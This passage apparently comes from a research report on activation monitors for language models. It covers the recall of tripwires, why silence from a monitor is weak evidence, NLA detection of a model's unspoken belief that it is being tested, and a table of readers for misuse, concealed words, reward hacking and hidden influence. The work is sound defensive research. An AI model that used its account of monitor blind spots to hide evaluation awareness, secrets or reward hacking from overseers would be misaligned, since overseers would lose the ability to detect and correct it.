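If a tripwire has a recall of 18%, the probability of a problem rises from 10% to 67% after an alarm but falls only to 8.4% without one. The lack of an alarm is strong evidence against a problem only when recall is very high, and recall is usually what operators know least about when problems are hidden.

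In the evaluation-awareness study, the NLA indicated awareness on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems. If the model was aware on all of them, the method's recall was 26%, and with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio of silence would be 0.75. If the model was aware on only those 26%, the recall was 100%, and silence would rule out awareness. The measured rate is the same in both cases, so an operator can't tell from it how strongly silence indicates that the model is unaware.

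A long run of conversations without an alarm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the monitor may be unable to detect the problem at all. Suppose a model has a hidden problem in every conversation. The monitor detects it in 5% of them, and raises false alarms in 1% of conversations with models that don't have the problem. If its errors were independent, 100 conversations without an alarm would have a combined likelihood ratio (problem versus no problem) of about 0.016, which is strong evidence of safety. But if there is an even chance that the monitor can't detect this kind of problem, perhaps because it reads the wrong layer, the ratio is about 0.51. More conversations without an alarm could not lower it below 0.5, because a monitor that can't detect the problem is silent equally often with and without it. To learn more, the operator would need a different way of reading the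 activations, or a planted example of the problem to test the monitor on.

A tripwire can also fail to fire because the judge misses a signal that is in the explanations. Sood gave a language-model judge pairs of explanations, one from a swayed answer and one from an unswayed answer, and asked it to identify which was which. He had added the same unusual word to every explanation of a swayed answer. The judge was right 43.0% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other, and he concluded that it could miss a perfect signal. The test was harsher than this suggests, because the word had nothing to do with influence, so detecting it would not have shown the judge which answer was swayed. The judge did very well when a sentence named the influence directly, and much worse when it had only the original explanations. An operator should therefore test the judge on realistic positive examples before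 treating the lack of an alarm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

### The targets compared

The table lists the most useful reader for each target, given the current evidence. It includes misuse by users because that is the only target for which developers have reported running activation monitors on large amounts of live traffic.

| Target | Best reader | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
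| Misuse by users | Probe on every token, then a text classifier | A month on live Claude traffic and about 198,000 attempts to break the system | Disguised requests, and harm spread over many conversations |
| Unspoken belief of being tested | NLA explanations, compared between groups of transcripts | 26% on SWE-bench Verified and under 1% on opted-in Claude.ai use | No calibration, and no reliable reading of a single conversation |
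| Word concealed through fine-tuning | NLA, on single activations or on differences from the original model | Torrielli and colleagues: own word at 12% to 25% of positions, another version's word at no more than 2.8% | The operator doesn't know the word, and ordinary secrets may leave fewer traces |
| Broad change caused by fine-tuning | Activation Difference Lens | Blasi Núñez and colleagues: average grade of 3.55 out of 5, against 2.67 for NLAs | Three small fine-tuned models, and a need for the original model |
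| Reward hacking | Probe if labels exist, together with a monitor's written reasoning | Both did better overall than explanations of a monitor's activations | Little systematic evidence from the agent's own activations |
| Reasoning within one forward pass | None reliable | 16% of explanations resembled a chain of thought in the most favorable case | Confabulation from the problem and the answer |
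| Whether an influence changed the answer | Running the model again without the influence, or a probe | Sood: AUC of 0.68 to 0.86 for probes and about 0.6 for explanations | The influence may be unknown or impossible to remove |
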